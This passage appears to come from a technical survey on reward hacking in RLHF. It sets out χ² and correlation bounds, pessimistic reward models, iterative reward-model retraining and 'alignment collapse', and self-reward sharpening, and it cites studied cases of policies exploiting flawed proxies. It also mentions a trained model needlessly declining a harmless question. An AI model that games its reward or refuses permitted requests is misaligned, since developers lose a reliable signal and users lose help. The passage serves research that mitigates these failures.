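In the three-answer example, the true reward rose before it fell. Theorems can guarantee such a rise for a fixed, flawed reward model if the policy stays near behaviour that the reward model mostly scores correctly. How near it must stay depends on the reward model's accuracy on that behaviour, which training does not reveal.

### A bound from correlation

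*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in familiar situations. In normal driving, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The paper calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. The two rewards may differ by any amount on behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

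To derive their bound, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy and set that policy's average to zero. The proxy reward is then r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Training changes how often each response occurs, and the χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures the size of this change. For a single prompt,

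χ² = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1

which is the coverage coefficient minus 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a change can move the average of any quantity by at most √χ² of its standard deviations. The remainder can therefore supply at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the gain in proxy reward, and the rest has to come from the true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Suppose that training raises the proxy reward by 1.5 standard deviations with χ² = 4. If the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards is 0.9, the remainder accounts for at most 0.87 standard deviations of the gain, so the true reward rises by at least 0.70 standard deviations. If r = 0.5, the remainder could account for up to 1.73, more than the whole gain, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement. In this example, it guarantees improvement only when r is above about 0.66.

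Making the right-hand side as large as possible leads to a penalized objective:

E[s] − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the score under the reference policy. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty.

In the three-answer example, the correlation between score and true reward is 0.90, so λ is about 0.094. The best policy under this objective answers A 94 percent of the time and C, the overrated answer, 6 percent of the time. Its true reward is 0.94, and the bound guarantees at least 0.88. The best KL-penalized policy has a true reward of about 0.65.

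For a language model, the correlation also depends on differences between prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss does not determine the level of the scores for each prompt, and some prompts allow better answers than others. The policy cannot influence either kind of difference, but both affect r and σ. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive, and their examples depend on such differences. Subtracting from each reward its average for each prompt under the reference policy removes these differences without changing any policy's gain.

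### How far the guarantee reaches

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution under the reference policy and training uses the ordinary KL penalty. A proxy gain of G standard deviations then comes with a KL divergence of G²/2 and a χ² divergence of exp(G²) − 1. Substituting these into the bound gives the gain beyond which it no longer guarantees improvement.

| Correlation r | Largest proxy gain with a guarantee | KL divergence at that point |
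|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Any positive correlation between the learned and true rewards guarantees some improvement from a small enough step. But the distance from the starting policy over which improvement is guaranteed grows slowly as the reward model improves, and even with a correlation of 0.99 it is less than 3 units of KL divergence. The true reward may well keep rising beyond that point, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees it.

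### Why χ² can protect where KL does not

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), while χ² depends on the average of the ratio itself. If a policy always gives C, which has a reference probability of 0.001, the ratio is 1,000 but its logarithm is only 6.9. The KL penalty for moving to rare responses is therefore small, even though the reward model's data cover those responses worst.

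The difference is largest when errors are heavy-tailed. The two policies that raised the average error by about 20 with almost no KL divergence both have a χ² divergence of about 100.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a χ² penalty to the KL penalty when training on human comparisons. The best policy then satisfies

π(y)/π₀(y) + log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = (s(y) − c)/β

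where c is a constant for each prompt. With the KL penalty alone, the first term is missing. A response that scores 10 points above c at β = 1 then becomes about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference policy, whereas the combined penalty makes it about 8 times as likely. In direct preference optimization, the change amounts to one extra term inside the loss.

Their guarantee is also stronger than that of Laidlaw and colleagues, which only compares the trained policy with the reference policy. The trained policy's shortfall in true reward against any comparison policy with coverage coefficient C shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of human comparisons. This holds however badly the data cover other policies, so with enough comparisons the trained policy comes close to the best policy that the data cover. The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry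 model with the true reward as the hidden score, so it treats human mistakes as random.

χ² compounds over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response, while the KL divergence adds, so χ² can become very large for long responses. Suppose training shifts each token in a 200-token response independently by a χ² of 0.05. The KL divergence for the whole response is about 5, but its χ² is about 17,000. At r = 0.9, the bound would then guarantee an improvement only if the score rose by more than 57 standard deviations. Because the guaranteed improvement is often zero for long responses, the theory is most useful there as a reason to prefer one penalty to another.

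### Penalizing χ² in practice

In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compute χ² over the situations an agent reaches as well as the actions it takes there. Comparing only the actions can miss a large change. If the reference policy leaves a safe state with probability 1 percent at each step and the trained policy with probability 2 percent, the KL divergence between their choices is only 0.004 per step. But after 100 steps, the reference policy is still in the safe state 37 percent of the time and the trained policy only 13 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities alone cannot guarantee an improvement in general, with any of the standard divergences. The two ways of measuring χ² agree for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

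To estimate the ratios, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. They tested the method on five tasks, each with a proxy that fails under strong optimization:

- Autonomous cars, rewarded for average traffic speed, block the on-ramps so that highway traffic flows freely.
- A lockdown policy for a simulated pandemic has a proxy reward that omits political cost.
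- A controller for insulin doses has a proxy that puts the cost of insulin before the patient's health.
- A chatbot trains on a small reward model, with a larger one as the gold reward.
- A robot that should water tomatoes also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

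| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than the reference policy. Policies trained with the χ² penalty beat the reference policy in all five tasks, and on the insulin task the penalty closed most of the gap to training on the true reward. For the chatbot, where the penalty applies to single responses, χ² did only slightly better than KL.

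However, these results use the best coefficient for each kind of penalty, which the researchers chose by comparing true rewards. The experiments therefore show that a good coefficient exists, but not whether a developer who has only the proxy reward could find it.

### The worst case over all correlated rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask for the policy that does best against the least favourable true reward, among all those with correlation r to the proxy. For any given policy, they find this worst case exactly. With all gains in standard deviations,

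true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For a proxy gain of 1.5, a χ² of 4 and r = 0.9, this newer bound guarantees an improvement of 0.77 instead of 0.70. Both bounds become positive when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), so the newer one guarantees a larger improvement but does not guarantee improvement for any additional policies.

The three-answer example attains this worst case. For all three KL-penalized policies in the earlier table, the formula gives exactly each policy's true reward. No sharper bound is possible from r, χ² and the proxy gain alone.

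Liu and colleagues trained policies for the same five tasks on this objective. They report better worst-case rewards than with the earlier χ² method, but policies trained with the earlier method got higher true reward in three of the five tasks (traffic, tomatoes and the chatbot). They also developed a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as infections and the smoothness of policy changes in the pandemic task. This restriction rules out implausible worst cases, and a developer can see from the worst-case weights which features the policy could be exploiting. In the pandemic task, this version raised the true reward from −11.01 to −9.90.

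The trained policies did improve true reward, but the bound did not guarantee those improvements. On the scale that Liu and colleagues use for worst-case reward, the reference policy scores 0, while their trained policies scored about −268 in traffic, −63 in the pandemic task, −1.7 on insulin and −1.4 on tomatoes. Training was meant to maximize this worst-case reward, and by that measure keeping the reference policy would have been better in all four tasks.

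Liu and colleagues also ran the earlier method on the tomato task with the coefficient from its formula, for correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. The resulting policies had a true reward between 0.11 and 0.84, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. If r was correct, an exact solution of the penalized objective could not have done worse than the reference policy. But actual training relies on an estimate of χ², and Liu and colleagues found that the classifier in the original method was trained too little to estimate the ratios well. Some policies also reached situations that never appeared in samples from the reference policy, where the correlation gives no information about the true reward.

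### Other ways to a pessimistic score

A χ² penalty is a form of pessimism because it subtracts an allowance for possible error in the reward model from the score. Other methods derive the allowance from the human comparisons, by finding the lowest score a response could have without contradicting them.

Zhihan Liu and colleagues proposed one such method in 2024, called regularized preference optimization (RPO). It looks for a reward model that fits the comparisons while giving the optimized policy as small a lead as possible over some baseline responses, such as those that people preferred. This sounds as though it needs two models that train against each other, but the closed-form solution for the KL penalty makes that unnecessary. If π is the best policy for a score s, then s(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the policy's penalized lead over the baseline responses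 leaves

−β · (average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the baseline responses)

Reducing the lead therefore means making the baseline responses more probable, as ordinary supervised training on them does. The full method is direct preference optimization with an added supervised loss.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that the KL penalty in RPO is unnecessary and makes RPO too cautious. Their method, PET, fine-tunes the reward model itself. At each step, best-of-n sampling picks the responses that the current reward model scores highest. Training then lowers their scores relative to those of a reference policy's responses, while a second loss term keeps the reward model consistent with the human comparisons. In the three-answer example, C would lose its high score because few comparisons involve it, so lowering the score would barely affect the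 fit, whereas lowering A's score would contradict many comparisons.

On a standard task of summarizing online posts, PET raised the share of best-of-n summaries that beat a human-written one from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. Xu and colleagues then trained a policy on the pessimistic reward model with no KL penalty. The policy had a large KL divergence from the data but still performed about as well as, or better than, direct preference optimization, RPO and the χ² method of Huang, Zhan and colleagues. A large KL divergence therefore does not prove reward hacking. The formal guarantee for PET still depends on coverage, since it compares PET only with best-of-n policies that the data cover.

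A stricter approach excludes unfamiliar behaviour. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) train the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in its own training data. A token is unsupported if it has zero probability in its context. During reinforcement learning, the method assigns the lowest possible value to every unsupported token and leaves the other values unchanged. To test this distinction, they compared a reward model's preferences with a gold model's. The two agreed on 75.91 percent of pairs with supported responses but only 58.10 percent of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50 percent.

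They prove that the policy improves at every step until it reaches the one the reward model rates best among policies that use only supported tokens, but the reward model was still wrong about a quarter of the supported pairs. A language model also gives every token some positive probability, so in practice a developer has to choose a cutoff for which tokens count as supported. In the three-answer example, a cutoff of 1 percent would exclude C and solve the problem, while a cutoff of 0.01 percent would let C through.

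A cheaper alternative estimates uncertainty from the reward model's last layer. This layer computes the score as a weighted sum of internal features. If φ is the vector of features for a response, the uncertainty of its score is proportional to

√(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ)

where Σ adds up the products φφᵀ over the training data. The result is large when a response combines features in a way that the data rarely do, and the method then lowers the score accordingly. It needs no additional reward models, unlike an ensemble. Dai and colleagues caution that such estimates may themselves generalize poorly to unfamiliar responses. An overrated response whose features look ordinary would get a small uncertainty and keep its high score.

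All these methods are pessimistic only about what the comparisons leave open, so they cannot correct a mistake that most raters share.

### Harmless and helpful errors

Pessimistic methods introduce errors of their own, since they underrate good responses that the data cover poorly. According to Shang and colleagues, the cost depends on which responses those are. In their simplest setting, where responses share no features, policy gradient changes a response's logit (its score before conversion into a probability) at the rate

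π(y) · (s(y) − average score)

A response gains ground only if it scores above the policy's current average. From this formula, Shang and colleagues sort errors into three groups.

Errors on very improbable responses barely affect training at first. Wrong scores below the starting policy's average are also harmless, unless they fall on the best response, which training would then suppress. For example, if the average is 0.3 and a response truly worth 0.1 gets a score of −0.5, training makes that response less likely, as it would with the correct score.

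Errors in the reward model can also speed up training. Suppose that the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20 percent, and all other responses have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. With correct scores, the mediocre response's logit grows about 18 times as fast as that of the best response, so the policy first concentrates on the mediocre one. It then stalls, because the gradient becomes very small when one response has nearly all the probability. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response scores above the average, and the policy moves straight to it. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the correct reward can take arbitrarily longer than training on the incorrect one if the best response starts out improbable enough.

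The familiar harmful error is a top score for a bad response. Shang and colleagues add a less obvious one, a middling score for a bad response that the starting policy gives often. This score is too low for the policy to favor that response in the end, but it can delay training as the mediocre response did.

These proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified policy, and the classification depends on true rewards that a developer does not have. The researchers therefore tested a partial substitute, a measure of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking when all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. They tested it on four language models and 13 reward models, with another reward model as the gold reward. It usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Knowing that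 some errors are harmless therefore does not yet give developers a reliable way to tell which reward models are safe to train on.

The classification is mildly encouraging for pessimistic methods, because underrating a bad or mediocre response does little harm and may speed up training. The serious harm occurs when a method underrates the best responses, which is most likely when the reference policy rarely gives them.

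### What the guarantees need from outside

Calculating the correlation r requires the true reward, which the learner never observes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor the earlier one has a principled way to choose r when it is unknown. One of their suggestions is to obtain true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, calculate the correlation, and put a confidence interval around it using Fisher's z-transformation.

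In the three-answer example, this procedure would often fail. A developer who checks 500 sampled answers has a 61 percent chance of not seeing C. The measured correlation would then be exactly 1, because the reward model scores A and B correctly, so the penalty would be zero and training would move the policy to C. Even with the penalty for a correlation of 0.99, the best policy always answers C. Fisher's formula assumes roughly normal data, and rare large errors violate that assumption.

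The developer could try to bound the reward model's error instead. Laidlaw and colleagues show that r is at least 0.9 if the mean squared error under the reference policy is at most 10 percent of the true reward's variance. But measuring that error also requires true rewards, and a small sample would miss the same rare answers.

Developers more often know a reward model's accuracy, the share of human comparisons it predicts correctly, than its correlation with the true reward. If the score and the true reward were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.9 would correspond to 86 percent accuracy, and the 76 percent that Dai and colleagues measured would correspond to a correlation of about 0.73. Without that assumption, the conversion can be far off. The reward model in the three-answer example picks the better of two different answers 99.4 percent of the time, but its correlation is only 0.90.

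Human comparisons also measure agreement with raters. If a reward model's scores correlate at 0.95 with the raters' judgements, and those judgements correlate at 0.7 with the true reward, the scores' correlation with the true reward could be as low as 0.44. A developer can measure the raters' reliability by comparing their judgements with known answers on tasks that people can check, but has to assume how well the judgements correlate with the true reward on tasks that nobody can check.

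Even an exact value of r would not extend the guarantee to the best possible policy. In the four-answer example, that policy always gives answer D, which is excellent but too rare under the starting policy to change the correlation noticeably. The policy gains 6.5 standard deviations of score, but its χ² is about a million, so the bound would require a gain of more than 440.

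## Mathematical models of a reward model retrained on its policy's outputs

The guarantees so far apply to a reward model that stays fixed while the policy trains against it. A developer can instead keep retraining the reward model on the policy's current outputs, as Christiano and colleagues did with Atari games. Developers hope the reward model will then learn about exactly the behaviour that matters.

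The three-answer example shows why this could work. The reference policy gives C, the worthless but overrated answer, once in a thousand times, so a hundred labelled answers from that policy would probably contain no C. After training at β = 0.25, about 91 of a hundred labelled answers from the policy would be C. Refitting the reward model to correct labels would lower C's score to 0. Training again from the reference policy at the same β would then give a true reward of 0.82 instead of 0.08.

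But the example's assumptions make the error easy to correct. C is the only overrated answer, the labels are correct, and the reward model can lower C's score without changing any other answer's score. A language model's reward model scores all answers with the same parameters, so lowering one score can change others.

### When the only reward is a classifier

The strongest theoretical support for retraining comes from adversarial imitation learning. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) consider a learner that has recordings of an expert doing a task but has no reward signal and cannot ask the expert for more. Their method trains a policy and a classifier together. In each round, the policy acts, an update trains the classifier to distinguish the policy's actions from the expert's, and a small update moves the policy towards actions that the classifier attributes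 to the expert.

Let p(s, a) be how often the policy takes action a in state s, as a share of all its actions, and let q(s, a) be the same for the expert. The classifier outputs D(s, a), its estimate of the probability that the action came from the policy. Its training maximizes

Σ [p · log D + q · log(1 − D)]

For each state and action, the maximum is at D = p/(p + q). The policy's reward is −log D, which then equals

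log(1 + q/p)

An action that the expert never takes earns 0, the lowest possible reward, however often the policy takes it. An action that the expert takes more often than the policy does earns a high reward, which falls as the policy takes the action more often. Suppose the expert in the three-answer example answers A 90 percent of the time, B 10 percent and C never. The ideal classifier would give these rewards.

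| Policy | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.199 | 0.800 | 0.001 | 1.71 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Mostly C | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.907 | 2.76 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Nearly always A | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.65 | 2.40 | – |
| Same as expert | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | – |

Substituting the ideal classifier back into its objective gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, minus log 4. Training the policy minimizes this divergence, KL(p ‖ m) + KL(q ‖ m), where m is the average of p and q. It is zero only when p and q are equal. Ho and Ermon also use the fact that these frequencies determine a policy uniquely, so the ideal solution reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly.

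The demonstrations determine where this process ends. If the developer replaced them with recordings of the policy itself, p and q would agree from the start, every action would receive a reward of log 2, and the reward would not favor any change to the policy. The method therefore works without an external reward signal, but every update of the classifier uses external information from the demonstrations.

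The demonstrations also limit how far the policy can improve. Although A is truly worth more than B, a policy that nearly always answers A gets a higher reward for B, so training pulls it back to answering B 10 percent of the time, as the expert does. Once the policy matches the expert, the classifier rewards A and B equally. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that rewards learned this way may not correspond to a true reward, even though they can lead a policy to match the expert's behaviour.

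Exactly matching a finite set of recordings would forbid every action missing from them, so Ho and Ermon use a neural network as the classifier, which generalizes between similar situations. They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, with experts trained on the true reward. On the harder tasks, the policy almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance, on a scale where random actions score 0. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every number of recordings they tried, while plain supervised imitation stayed below about 60 percent. Supervised imitation needed fewer recordings on one task, controlling a simple reaching arm.

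Two older methods in the same comparison restricted the reward to weighted sums of chosen features. They search for a policy that does at least as well as the expert under every reward in that class. If the class contains the true reward, such a policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert on the task. Otherwise, it can do well on every reward in the class and still do badly on the task. On a simulated four-legged robot, both methods produced policies consistently worse than random actions. A reward model that cannot represent the true reward can thus fail even when it keeps training on the policy's latest behaviour.

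### The policy as leader

RLHF usually retrains the reward model on preference labels, which can in principle make the policy better than any demonstrator. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader, and the reward model is the follower because it trains on the policy's outputs. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a 2024 method called STA-RLHF assigns the roles the same way. Gauthier and colleagues add an explicit formula for what the policy gains by anticipating the reward model's response.

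Write θ for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. Let J(θ, φ) be the usual objective, the average score minus the KL penalty, and let φ*(θ) be the reward model that best fits the labels on the outputs of policy θ. If the developer retrains the reward model fully after each change of policy, the policy's eventual result is J(θ, φ*(θ)). By the chain rule, its gradient has two parts:

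∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

Standard algorithms follow only the first part, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second part, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering gradient, accounts for how changing the policy changes the data, which changes the reward model and therefore the score.

They show that following both parts is the same as ordinary policy gradient on a modified reward. For a response y to prompt x, this reward is

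s(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Here g is the direction in the reward model's parameter space that would most increase the policy's average score. I(x, y), the response's influence, is how the fitted parameters would shift if that response appeared slightly more often in the training data. A response therefore gets a bonus if training the reward model on it would raise the policy's scores, and a penalty if it would lower them.

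### Why the missing term penalizes overrated outputs

Suppose that the reward model trains on true rewards with squared error, so its loss on one response is ½(s − R)². The gradient of this loss is (s − R)∇s, where ∇s is the direction in parameter space that raises the response's own score. Training moves the parameters against the gradient. If the response is overrated, s − R is positive and training on it lowers its score. If it is underrated, training raises its score. The exact formula also involves the curvature of the loss and the scores of the policy's other outputs, so an overrated response can occasionally earn a bonus, when lowering its score would raise the others. Gauthier and colleagues simplify the term to

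−(s − R) · ‖∇s‖²

which is always a penalty for an overrated response and always a bonus for an underrated one.

Anticipating the reward model should help in this setting. Suppose the reward model adds an adjustable constant to every score. The best least-squares fit then makes the average score on the policy's outputs equal to their average true reward, since otherwise shifting the constant would reduce the error. So J(θ, φ*(θ)) equals the average true reward minus the KL penalty, even if the reward model is too crude to score individual responses correctly. A policy that followed both parts of the gradient would therefore be optimizing the true objective.

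However, this depends on the labels. If raters overrate a kind of response, the average score matches their average rating, and the policy that anticipates retraining maximizes that rating. Its modified reward includes a bonus for any response that raters would score higher than the reward model currently does, whether the response is excellent or misleading. Gauthier and colleagues note that responses which push the reward model towards overestimating them get a positive bonus. Anticipating retraining makes the policy more honest in effect when the labels are true, but if they are flawed, the bonus rewards it for producing training data that spread the flaw.

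Comparisons determine only differences between scores, so the average score no longer has to equal the average true reward, which weakens the argument further. Gauthier and colleagues derive a corresponding term for comparisons that replaces s − R with the reward model's overconfidence, defined as its predicted probability that the policy's response beats a reference response minus the true probability.

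### How retraining can settle on a poor policy

Gauthier and colleagues call what happens when the policy ignores the second part of the gradient "alignment collapse". In their account, the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and by the time retraining corrects those scores, the policy has moved on to other outputs that the reward model has not yet been trained on. They also say that retraining reinforces the errors, but this description fits less well when the labels are true, since training on an overrated output then lowers its score.

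Their theorem about the gradient does not show that collapse must occur. They prove a poor outcome only for an idealized case with a linear reward model, and one number is enough to illustrate it. Suppose a response is a number y, its true reward is

R(y) = 10 · exp(−0.3 · (y − 3.46)²)

and the policy pays a cost of 0.1y², which stands in for the KL penalty. The best response is near y = 3.35, with a true reward of 9.96. The reward model can only multiply y by a weight w, so its score is wy. Given w, the policy chooses the y that maximizes its score minus the cost, which is y = 5w. The reward model then adjusts w slightly towards the true reward of that response, and the cycle repeats.

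When w starts small, the policy's output grows and reaches the peak of the true reward. There, w is about 0.69 and the score is 2.4, far below the true reward of 10, so retraining increases w and the policy moves past the peak. The process stops at y = 4.99, where the score and the true reward are both about 4.98, about half the true reward at the peak.

The reward model never overrates the policy's output during this process, and its final score for that output is exactly right. But beyond the peak it wrongly predicts that a larger y would earn more reward, because a line through zero with a positive slope always scores a larger y higher. If the reward model could also adjust the line's intercept, and the policy's outputs varied a little, the fitted line would slope downward beyond the peak and the policy would turn back. Safe training therefore requires a reward model that is accurate on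 the policy's current outputs and can also represent how the true reward changes in the directions in which the policy can move.

In the simulation that accompanies this analysis, responses have 50 dimensions, only three of which affect the true reward. Under standard retraining, the policy increasingly used the other 47 to raise its score while the true reward fell. Gauthier and colleagues then added the simplified penalty to the policy's objective, a method they call foresighted policy optimization. They used the true reward to compute the penalty, and the policy ended close to the ideal response.

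### Larger reward models and longer memories

A second simulation replaced the linear reward model with a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. The network trained on the 50 most recent samples, and each of the 4,000 rounds added five new ones. Standard retraining first moved towards the best response and then drifted away, while foresighted optimization, which again had access to the true reward, reached the best response. The results held across five random seeds.

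Gauthier and colleagues also varied the reward model's size and the number of past samples kept, without changing the standard policy training. Collapse largely disappeared when the reward model had 256 units per layer instead of 32. Keeping 500 samples instead of 1 did not reliably prevent collapse, but the standard method came close to the best response when every past sample was kept. They conclude that collapse is particularly likely when the reward model is too small to represent the true reward.

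These results suggest that collapse is easier to avoid than the paper's title implies, because a developer can enlarge a reward model and store old data without any new theory. Adding units to the reward model helped here because the true reward was a single smooth peak in ten dimensions. The results are less reassuring for tasks where the true reward depends on things no available reward model can judge, such as whether a long argument is sound.

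The derivation also requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction, so that each policy has exactly one best reward model, which shifts smoothly as the policy changes. Neural networks generally violate this condition. Gauthier and colleagues measured the curvature at 81 points during one run of the neural-network simulation and found a downward-curving direction at every one. They also found that policy updates from their simplified influence calculation pointed in nearly the same direction as those from the fuller formula, which accounts for curvature (average cosine similarity 0.956). But the fuller formula also requires strong convexity, so this agreement does not show that either one predicts how the network would respond to new data.

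### The test on a small language model

Because a practical version of the method cannot use true rewards to compute the penalty, Gauthier and colleagues estimate it from the reward model's recent changes. If the latest update lowered a response's score, the response was probably overrated, so the method lowers its score further when choosing what the policy should learn from. This "lookahead" version needs no labels for the responses it is choosing between, but it relies on updates that came from training on labels.

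They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model, for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In each round, the policy wrote eight short responses, the method picked one, and the policy was trained to make that response more likely. A frozen copy of the same Llama model then supplied a preference between the chosen response and one that the copy had generated. The reward model was trained on that preference, with updates only to its last layer.

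The researchers then compared the trained models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, using another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, as the judge.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true preferences against standard retraining | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction against standard retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
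| Correction with true preferences against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The reward model was trained on outside preference labels in every condition, including standard retraining, so the experiment does not test whether a policy and a reward model could correct each other without such labels. The version with the clearest advantage also had more outside information than the version it was compared with, because it used the frozen model's preferences to choose among all eight responses. Some of its advantage may come from that extra information rather than from anticipating the reward model.

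The lookahead comparison is fairer, but its result is weaker. The one-sided p-value of 0.029 accounts for chance variation between prompts but not between training runs, since each method had only one run. The estimate did work as intended, and its sign matched that of the reward model's true overconfidence for 93 percent of candidate responses.

The "true" preferences in this test are also an odd stand-in for human judgement. The frozen model's preferred response is whichever one it assigns the higher probability, token by token, so the gold reward favours text like the model's own, whereas TruthfulQA measures truthfulness. Foresighted optimization may have improved truthfulness by keeping the policy closer to its starting point, or by making it more cautious. In the paper's sample answers, the version with true preferences several times declines to give information, even on a harmless question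 about which Gulf federation's name begins with "United". None of the reported comparisons includes the untrained model, so it is unclear whether any of the three methods improved on it.

### Training a model against the policy that would exploit it

Gauthier and colleagues change how the policy trains. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, change what the learned model trains for. They mainly study world models, for which the usual aim is a low average prediction error. Dann and colleagues instead look for the world model whose worst error about any policy's value is smallest:

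minimize over models the maximum over policies of |true value − predicted value|

This is a game between the model and a policy chosen to expose the model's errors. If a reward model replaces the world model, the inner maximum is the largest gap, across all policies, between a policy's expected score and its true reward.

Their basic bound depends on coverage. If no policy takes any action more than κ times as often as it appears in the training data, then for a single prompt, the reward model's error in estimating any policy's value is at most κ times its average error on the data. In the three-answer example, κ is 1,000 and the average error is 0.003, so the bound is 3, the same as the earlier coverage bound for a policy that always answers C. If the data contained the three answers equally often, κ would be 3, and a reward model with the same average error on those data would misestimate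 any policy's value by at most 0.009.

Such data is hard to collect without knowing in advance where a policy might go. Dann and colleagues prove that the worst error in a policy's value is at most a constant times the largest total of one-step errors that any policy can accumulate. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore find the model's weak points, using the model's error as the reward. Their algorithm alternates between running a policy that reaches places where the model is wrong and retraining the model on what happened there. In a regularized version of this game between policy and model, the time-averaged model and data distribution approach an equilibrium if each side's learning algorithm does almost as well over time as its best fixed choice.

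Dann and colleagues compared their method with a standard one on four simulated control tasks. They gave each method a million steps in the real environment, then trained new policies entirely inside the learned simulators. With their method, the policies came close to the best possible performance in all four tasks, while the standard method's simulators failed in three. The simulators had to predict rewards as well as movements, but the environment reported the correct reward at every step.

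Taking an action in the environment can reveal an error in a world model, but the error in a reward model is |R − s|, and no experiment reveals R. Dann and colleagues say that this error is unknown in RLHF and that human feedback has to take its place. Their loop, in which the policy maximizes the current score, is essentially that of Christiano and colleagues. Dann and colleagues describe their objective as arguably the one that iterative RLHF is meant to solve.

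The theory only partly carries over to a policy that maximizes the score. Such a policy will find responses that the reward model overrates, but maximizing the score does not lead it to try excellent responses that the reward model underrates. The theorem's error-seeking policy would look for both, but finding them requires knowing the errors first. Measuring each error also requires a human judgement, and the measurement is only as good as that judgement. If raters approve of a confident wrong answer and the reward model gives it a high score, the measured error is zero, and nothing would lead an error-seeking policy back to it.

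## Mathematical models of a policy that rewards itself

A reward computed from the policy's own outputs lacks the outside labels that can expose errors when a developer retrains a reward model. Researchers can still prove where training on such a reward leads, and most of their theorems describe sharpening, in which the policy puts more probability on the outputs it already favored.

### Majority voting, round by round

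With the majority-vote reward of 1 or 0, the closed-form solution of the KL-penalized objective multiplies the probability of every response ending in the majority answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. If p is the majority answer's share before the update, its new share is

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Its odds, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by a factor of exactly e^(1/β). He and colleagues repeat this step, using each round's policy as the reference policy for the next. Suppose β = 1 and the policy gives one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, the correct answer 35 percent of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time.

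| Round | Majority answer (wrong) | Correct answer | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

If the majority answer had been correct, its share would have grown in exactly the same way, because correctness appears nowhere in the formula.

Across many problems, this process moves the policy's accuracy towards the accuracy of its initial majority votes. Suppose there are ten problems. The policy has a 60 percent chance of answering each of the first six correctly, and the other four are like the one in the table. After many rounds, it always answers the first six correctly and always gets the other four wrong, so its average accuracy rises from 50 to 60 percent. The developer could have reached the same accuracy without training by sampling many answers to each problem and taking the majority vote.

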